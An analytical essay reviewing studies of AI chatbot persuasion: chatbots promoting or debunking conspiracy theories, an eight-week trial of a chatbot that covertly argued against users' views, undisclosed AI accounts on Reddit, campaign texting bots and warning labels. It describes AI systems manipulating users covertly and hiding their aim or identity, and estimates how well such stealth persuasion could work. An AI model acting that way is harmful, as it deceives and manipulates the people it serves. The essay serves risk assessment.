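*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects. When the team told it to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points, but the fall was still 11.0.

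In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people chatted with one of four newer models. Before and after the chat, they also wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Nobody published anything, so the experiment didn't measure actual sharing.

When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would probably post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had much less effect on posts.

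| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points) | Change in share who would post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

In conversations where the model did as instructed, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did. This is a fairer figure than the ratio of 28 from averaging over all four models, because GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it. None of the three increases in the table is statistically significant on its own, but combining them using the published p-values gives a rise of about 8 points, with a rough interval from 2 to 14. Promotion therefore probably made people more willing to post in favour of the theory, though by much less than their change in belief might suggest.

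Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. In Ajzen's terms, the chatbot changed people's beliefs without changing the social pressure they expected. This explanation is supported by the finding that debunking affected posts more than promotion did, even among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the chatbot's side. Someone who still half-believes a theory may now know what a sceptical friend would say about it.

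The size of each person's change in belief may also matter. Costello and colleagues argue that belief can't explain the difference in posts, because the average changes were nearly the same in both directions. But in the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion, and the fourth experiment showed a similar pattern. If people post only when they feel fairly sure, a few large changes could affect posts more than many small ones. But this can't account for the people whose beliefs did not move.

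A third possibility is that some people readily post about such theories and others almost never do. After debunking, posts for the theory fell by nearly as much as posts against it rose, as we would expect if the same people had mostly switched sides. Promotion would have less effect on posting if most of the willing posters already favoured the theory, because it would then have to get people who rarely post to start posting.

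The beliefs that promotion produced may also have been weak. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. An experiment could separate this explanation from concern about reputation by telling a randomly chosen group that their posts would be anonymous. Anonymity should increase promotion's effect on posting if people are worried about their reputation, but make little difference if their new beliefs are simply weak.

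## What happens when a chatbot persuades during ordinary use?

In most of the political experiments described so far, people discussed an issue with a chatbot because the study required it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure" and point out that most research on AI persuasion depends on it. People who open a chatbot at home usually want help with something else. Anyone who wanted to use the chatbot to change their politics would have to work political arguments into those conversations.

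Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether this works. The preregistered field experiment ran for eight weeks and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups:

- The stealth group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
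- The open-persuasion group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| Treatment | Shift in attitude (SD) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes more than ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

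### What the open conversation rules out

The open-persuasion group is a positive control, meaning that it received a treatment researchers expected to work. Its members came from the same pool as the stealth group, and their attitudes changed a lot. The stealth treatment's small effect is therefore unlikely to be due to unusually stubborn participants or questions too crude to detect a change. It also can't be because nearly everyone had already made up their mind about the policy. The seven-week nutrition trial had no such group, which is one reason its results were so hard to interpret.

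The effect of the open conversation was also about the size expected from survey experiments. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's UK experiment, one standard deviation was about 27 points on the 0–100 scale. By that conversion, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD is about 10 points, close to the average of 9.4 in the *Levers* experiments. The scales and issues differ, so the match is only approximate, but Kalla's results give no reason to doubt the survey experiments' findings about people who do discuss politics with a persuasive chatbot.

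The stealth and open treatments differed in much more than secrecy, however. The open conversation was devoted to persuasion, and it came after the period of ordinary use, so its arguments were probably fresher when people gave their final answers. Fading could therefore explain some of the gap. In the *Levers* experiments, around 40% of the effect remained after a month. If every stealth user had received the equivalent of an open conversation a month before the final questions, we would expect

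$$0.4 \times 0.36 \approx 0.14 \text{ SD}$$

to remain. That is still about four times what Kalla found, so most stealth users must have received something much weaker than an open conversation, or nothing at all.

### How often does a policy come up?

Most people use AI assistants for practical tasks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 84.4% of 625 active ChatGPT users named productivity as their most frequent use. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which the largest categories were practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). Politics can come up in any of these, but a particular economic policy probably comes up rarely. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming relatively little political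 news even if AI use becomes widespread.

If Kalla's estimate averages over everyone in the stealth group, it includes any users who never mentioned the policy. Assuming that the chatbot had no effect on those users,

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share who raised the policy} \times \text{effect on those who did}$$

The same average of 0.034 SD is compatible with very different combinations of the two.

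| Share of users who raised the policy | Implied effect on those users (SD) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

If about one user in ten raised the policy, stealth persuasion worked about as well on them as an open conversation, but if every user did, it hardly worked at all. A share of 5% is hard to believe, because a few hidden arguments would then be nearly twice as effective as a conversation devoted to persuasion.

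One in ten is not an absurdly low guess. Someone who has two conversations a day with a chatbot has 112 in eight weeks. If one conversation in a thousand touches on the policy, the chance that it comes up at least once is

$$1 - 0.999^{112} \approx 11\%$$

If the topic comes up in one conversation in a hundred, the chance of exposure is 68%. These figures hold only if all users are equally likely to bring it up. In practice, a few people who follow economic news might raise it every week while most never do, which would lower the share exposed. Using a study's own chatbot may also have changed what people typed. Some participants might have kept political questions for their usual assistant or avoided them altogether.

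Researchers could use chat logs to compare users who raised the policy in the stealth group with users who raised it in the control group. This comparison would be fair because the stealth chatbot has not yet argued about the policy when a user first mentions it, so the persuasion can't have caused the mention. Comparing stealth users who raised the policy with those who didn't would be misleading, because people interested in a policy differ from people who never think about it.

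If stealth persuasion failed mainly because economic policy rarely came up, it could still work on subjects that people often ask chatbots about, such as what to buy. The chatbot in Fang and colleagues' retail experiments, for example, raised sales among customers who had come to the site to shop. A policy might also come up much more often in the weeks before a referendum on it. An operator could instead have the chatbot bring up the subject itself, though users would be more likely to notice.

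### A few sentences in a conversation about something else

Even when the policy did come up, a stealth chatbot could probably say less about it. In the expert-persuader experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims in a conversation about one stance. Users would soon notice if a chatbot answered a question about a payslip with 37 claims against the minimum wage. If persuasion depends on the amount of information, as Hackenburg and colleagues think, making fewer claims would make a stealth chatbot much less persuasive.

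People may also pay less attention to what a chatbot says during ordinary use. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, and persuasion needs both. Survey experiments make sure that participants receive the message. Before the conversations in the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a single issue, asked three questions about it and had them write down the reasons for their view. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, participants could spend up to 500 seconds with a chatbot on one proposal, such as a $15 federal minimum wage. Somebody who wants a spreadsheet formula has no such preparation and may skim everything else in the reply. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader.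 But don’t panic, yet*, had argued before Kalla's results appeared that getting someone's attention is much harder than being persuasive.

Chatbots seem to persuade more when their aim is hidden. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's UK experiment, showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its effect. But hiding the aim doesn't guarantee success. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), participants talked with chatbots that concealed their aim of changing views on defence spending. A chatbot arguing for higher spending moved some people when it stressed economic stability and national strength, but people with strong views were more likely to resist or to become firmer in their original position.

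The other part of stealth is toning down the arguments so that nobody notices them, and this seems to be costly. The eBook experiment gives a rough idea of how costly. Sponsored books made up 26.8% of choices with the neutral chatbot, 61.2% with the persuasive one and 40.7% with the covert one, so the covert version kept

$$\frac{40.7 - 26.8}{61.2 - 26.8} \approx 40\%$$

of the effect, although this comparison isn't fully randomised. In Kalla's experiment, stealth achieved only about 9% of the open conversation's effect. If toning down costs as much in politics as in bookselling, it explains a good part of the gap but leaves the rest to exposure, attention and fading. With a 60% loss from toning down and no other loss, an average of 0.034 SD would imply that about a quarter of users had raised the policy.

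*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) gave some reason to expect stealth persuasion to work better than this. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking with a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. Tomaino suggests that this is one way an AI's biases could become its users' biases. The same reluctance to argue could have helped both of Kalla's persuasive treatments, but it evidently wasn't enough to make the stealth version work well. People who rarely meet an argument, or barely read it, have little to argue against.

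### Persuasion that people did not sign up for

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes one other field experiment in covert AI persuasion on people who had not been recruited for a study. The researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts that joined debates on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They abandoned the study after a backlash. According to The Decoder, they and the University of Zurich acknowledged that the experiment had broken the forum's rules but argued that the importance of the subject justified it.

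Unlike Kalla's chatbot, which hid its aim, the Reddit experiment hid the persuader's identity. People who post on r/ChangeMyView choose the topic and ask to hear the other side, so the accounts didn't have to wait for a subject to come up or compete with another task for attention. Even a strong result there would be weak evidence of what happens when an assistant slips political arguments into help with an email. *How Far Did They Go?* later analysed the AI accounts' comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. It examines how the accounts presented identities and claimed authority, which helps explain their tactics but doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

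An AI can also raise the subject itself by phoning people. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment in which an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the outcome depended on the topic and the person. This is still open persuasion, because the AI calls to argue.

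The vaccine trial in Chinese schools by Hou and colleagues came closer to everyday use, since parents could open the chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks. But they knew it was about the HPV vaccine, and they got repeated reminders. Together with the retail experiments, the trial suggests that chatbots can affect what people do outside a paid session if people already have the subject in mind when they start using them. Kalla's participants had no similar reason to ask a chatbot about an economic policy.

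### Could one percentage point still matter?

AI assistants have so many users that even a tiny effect could affect many people. If a chatbot with 100 million users covertly moved 1% of them to the other side of a policy question, that would be a million people.

The total effect on public opinion would be smaller, because Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's own view, so some of the changes among supporters and opponents would cancel out. An operator with a single goal could win over only people who started on the other side. If they made up half of the users, and the effect on them was 1 percentage point, the operator would gain 500,000 supporters. That could still decide a close referendum if people voted in line with their new opinion, which the experiment did not test.

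It is much less certain that the 1 point is real. Suppose that the three groups were equal in size, with about 1,053 people each, that nobody dropped out, and that opinion on the yes-or-no question was evenly split. The margin of error would then be about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 + 0.25}{1053}} \approx 4.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

Adjusting for people's answers before the experiment would narrow the margin of error to about 2.6 points if the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8. On those assumptions, the interval for the stealth effect would run from about −1.6 to 3.6 points. An operator trying to win over 50 million opponents could then lose as many as 800,000 people or gain as many as 1.8 million. The experiment is strong evidence against a stealth effect close to 21 points, but it doesn't rule out a shift large enough to matter in a close vote.

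To confirm an effect of 1 point with the usual 80% power, researchers would need a far larger study, with about 39,000 people in each group, or about 14,000 with the same adjustment for earlier answers. An AI company could run one that size on its own users quite easily, but few academics could.

Eight weeks is also short compared with the years for which people may use an assistant. If the effect grew at a constant rate, a year of stealth persuasion would produce

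$$\frac{52}{8} \times 0.034 \approx 0.22 \text{ SD}$$

which is more than half the effect of the open conversation. But earlier arguments fade while new ones arrive. If 40% of an effect survives each month, only about 16% survives two months, and repeated eight-week periods would level off at

$$\frac{0.034}{1 - 0.16} \approx 0.04 \text{ SD}$$

In the longer follow-up of the expert-persuader experiments, about 15% of the effect remained after 5 to 10 months, so the true figure could be somewhat higher than 0.04. Even very little fading would keep the total well below 0.22.

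Effects this small are hard to detect in election results. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) checks whether the side that used more AI did better than the polls predicted. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. That counts against a large effect of AI-generated ads, but these are static messages, and a polling error of four points would hide a half-point shift in opinion caused by a chatbot.

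## How many people would a persuasive chatbot reach, and at what cost?

A chatbot can influence an election only through the voters who talk with it, so its average effect on the electorate depends on how many of them do. If 2% of voters accept a conversation that moves them 10 points, the average over all voters moves by

$$0.02 \times 10 = 0.2 \text{ points}$$

A leaflet that half of all voters read would do slightly better than that, even if it moved each reader by only half a point. Extra persuasiveness also adds little to the average when few people take part. In the expert-persuader experiments, the AI moved people 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, but if 2% of voters took part, that difference would add less than 0.1 points to the average across all voters.

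### What it costs to start a conversation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated what a campaign would pay for each person it persuaded, including the cost of getting people to talk to the chatbot. They first ran two survey experiments on Prolific to compare chatbots with campaign videos.

The first experiment was about letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The 5,198 American participants either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the policy, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points a month later. The second experiment, with 5,267 people, covered three policies and replaced the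 teacher with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the advertisements, and slightly worse on one of the two measures.

Chen and colleagues then tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot. They assumed that 5% of those who talked would still be persuaded a month later, as in the first experiment.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
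|---|---|---|
| Unpaid: adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Paid: Meta adverts offering $1 for a chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid: Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The adverts that offered participants no payment cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went on getting people's attention. The figures for Meta count anyone who sent the chatbot at least one message. Of the 102 people who messaged it for $1, only 73 sent a second message, and counting only those 73 would raise the cost per person persuaded from $53 to about $73.

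The estimate for traditional campaigning was $100 per person persuaded, based on unskippable YouTube video adverts at $50 per thousand views. The published version of the paper gives $48 to $75 for chatbots and the same $100 for traditional methods, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* These are all costs per person who comes to support a policy, although the paper often calls them costs per vote.

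The comparison depends heavily on how much of a video's effect survives outside a survey, where people may not be paying attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose median answer was 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, because campaign adverts often have tiny effects in practice and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. The cost of an advert per person persuaded is then

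$$\frac{\$0.05 \text{ per view}}{0.05 \times \text{share of the effect that survives}}$$

| Share of the video's effect that survives | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|
| 1% (the figure they used) | $100 |
| 2% | $50 |
| 14% (the experts' median) | $7 |
| 60% (the highest answer) | $1.70 |

If more than about 2% of the video's effect survives, adverts are as cheap as the chatbot or cheaper. The chatbot's estimate assumes that all of its effect survives. Someone who has chosen to chat is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot should keep more of its effect, but assuming it keeps all of it is generous. If half survived, the chatbot's cost would double to between $96 and $148. The team also found from the transcripts that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came from Meta. I don't think these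 figures show which method is cheaper.

Finding enough people to talk to the chatbot would be hard. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advert offering $1, and 73 of them (0.9%) had a conversation of at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would start about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people.

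Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional advertising is easier to scale up. They project that a month on YouTube would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them, about the same proportion as the Meta advert. But this again assumes that 1% of the video's effect survives. If 14% survives, which is the experts' median, the same month would persuade about 294,000.

Newer chatbots have probably lowered the cost per person persuaded. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven newer models on two issues and found that they changed attitudes more than campaign advertisements did. A model with twice the lasting effect would halve that cost, but it wouldn't make anyone more likely to click on the advert for the chatbot.

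### Chatbots in the 2026 US campaigns

Campaigns also start conversations by texting people. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of candidates who used LLM chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterms, including Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". The campaigns load the chatbots with approved material, and the chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. The chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

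Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports figures from two companies that sell these chatbots. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had about half of its target of 100 campaigns by July 2026. A person almost always writes the opening text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Vector Political had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

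Vector Political also says that 5% to 10% of people reply. If each text had gone to a different person, at least 125,000 people would have replied, far more than the number of conversations. People may have received several texts each, or the company may count only longer exchanges as conversations. The company says that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, which would be between 0.5% and 2% of everyone contacted. The 2% in the opening example is therefore at the top of the range for conversations as long as those in the experiments.

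An earlier campaign had a similar response. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, which supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a Convos chatbot to text voters the group had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded.

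| Attempt to start conversations | Contacts | Conversations or replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert offering $1 | 8,253 people | 73 | 0.9% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

All three rates are close to 1%, even though the adverts offered payment and the texts did not. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because a reply may be a single word and Vector Political counts texts instead of people.

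Taylor's easy win isn't evidence that the chatbot helped, because the race was lopsided and Wisconsin Public Radio reports no comparison with similar voters who received no texts. If the conversations had worked as well as those in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, they would have persuaded about 5% of the 10,000 people who replied, or about 500 people. Replies and conversations show that voters used the chatbots, but not that anyone changed their mind. CBS News cites early research for its claim that the approach can work.

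Texting should cost less than advertising, but a 1% reply rate uses up much of the saving. If 5% of the people who reply are persuaded, a campaign has to send

$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 0.05} = 2{,}000 \text{ texts}$$

for each of them. At 2 cents a text, a price I have chosen only for illustration, that would be $40, not far below the cheapest chatbot estimate. The reply rate may also fall as more campaigns send texts. One Ohio voter told Javaid about receiving up to five political texts a day, and Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it.

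Phone calls might hold people's attention better. In April 2026, a Republican operative told the news site Axios that AI agents would soon phone voters to persuade them (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Such calls may face legal obstacles, because federal regulators made AI-generated voice calls illegal after New Hampshire voters received calls faking Joe Biden's voice in 2024.

### What happens when people know what the chatbot is doing?

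Some governments now require chatbots to identify themselves. Javaid reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots in the European Union have had to make sure users know they are talking to an AI.

Labelling a chatbot as AI probably won't make it much less persuasive. In the UK experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect, but an AI label alone did almost nothing, probably because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one with no label, said they had talked with an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label thought they had seen one. A label might matter more on a short text in a candidate's voice, which is harder to recognise as AI.

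Participants who were told the chatbot's aim also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it than those who saw only the label. In a real campaign, disclosure might also discourage people from replying at all. If it halved both the share of people who reply and the effect on each of them, the campaign would keep a quarter of its influence.

But a campaign can lie about its chatbot's aim. A general warning doesn't depend on what the campaign admits. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this kind of warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot that usually argued against their view, some participants read that people can instruct LLMs to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Warnings reduced attitude change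 by 48% (interval 37% to 60%).

In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this added little. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. Together with the UK result, this suggests that people become harder to persuade once they suspect a chatbot is trying to persuade them, even if they don't know which side it will argue for.

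The 48% could understate how much a warning reduces persuasion, because some of the change in both groups was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent, and neither experiment had a neutral chat to measure it. If people move 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, and 2 points in each case are regression to the mean, the warning has reduced persuasion from 6 points to 2, or by two-thirds rather than half. The 48% could also be too high, because a warning about manipulation gives participants a strong hint that the researchers want them to resist. Participants also read it immediately before the chat, whereas a public information campaign might reach people weeks earlier.

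Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI. They did not test whether the warning also makes people resist accurate advice, such as a chatbot's answers about vaccines.

Telling people that a text comes from an AI could backfire by lowering their resistance, if they react to political chatbots as people did in the studies by Tomaino. Participants in those studies argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. In pilot studies, many participants said that an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance.

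The first experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence against this. Their chatbot told some people it was human and others it was an AI, and its effects on the two groups differed by 0.00 points on a five-point scale. The margin of error was about 0.065, less than a fifth of the chatbot's total effect of 0.36. Perhaps people argue about immigration whoever they are talking to, but argue about the best time to exercise only if they think the other side might give way. It's also possible that many of the people who were told the chatbot was human didn't believe it.

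### Is attention the bottleneck?

The reply rates of about 1% are good evidence for Simon's view that attention is the main obstacle, at least for chatbots that have to approach strangers. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, similarly predicted in The Spokesman-Review that it will be very hard to get people even to engage with these chatbots outside experiments.

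Tadepalli goes further and argues that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use persuasive AI, so if it worked outside studies, we should be able to see the results. He finds no evidence of them. This is a strong argument against the claim that chatbots swing elections by several points, but a much weaker one against small effects, which nobody would expect to see. If 1% of the people a campaign texts reply, and the chatbot persuades 5% of those, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.05 percentage points. Even a randomised trial would need nearly 16 million people in each group to detect that reliably.

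Campaigns could learn more by studying only the people who reply. A trial that randomly gave half of these people a neutral conversation would need about 3,100 participants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points, and Defend Our Courts had over 10,000 people reply. But campaigns have little reason to publish such results. A partner at Vector Political told Javaid that candidates don't want to share their "secret sauce" and aren't sure how the public will react to the technology. The lack of published evidence is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbots don't work.

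Others think the attention problem is already largely solved, because people seek out chatbots themselves. *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, calls the hundreds of millions who use tools like ChatGPT each week a "captive audience". An outside campaign can't put its arguments into those conversations, but the company that runs the chatbot, or anyone who managed to tamper with it, could do so without paying for adverts or waiting for replies.

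A large audience doesn't guarantee much influence, since the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations on average. At the UK conversion of 27 points to a standard deviation, that is still more than a texting campaign would achieve by moving the 1% who reply by 10 points:

$$\text{assistant: } 0.034 \times 27 \approx 0.9 \text{ points} \qquad \text{texting: } 0.01 \times 10 = 0.1 \text{ points}$$

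The assistant has about nine times as much influence per person reached. This comparison is rough because the assistant's true effect could be close to zero and the scales differ. Still, it suggests that the main risk from small effects comes from whoever controls a widely used assistant, and that we can learn little about that risk from reply rates.

Covert influence could also go unnoticed. An effect of under one point would be too small to distinguish from ordinary polling error, and users can't compare their assistant's answers with the answers other people get. The lack of evidence for covert influence is therefore not reassuring, but the difficulty of detecting it doesn't show that anyone is attempting it.

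The two sides may also disagree about what counts as persuasion. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses the term to include capturing attention, building relationships and deceiving people, as well as winning an argument. Linch thinks that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but that we understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Tadepalli writes that AIs can out-debate people but "can't make you listen". If AI can learn to get people to listen, today's reply rates may be a poor guide to those of later systems.
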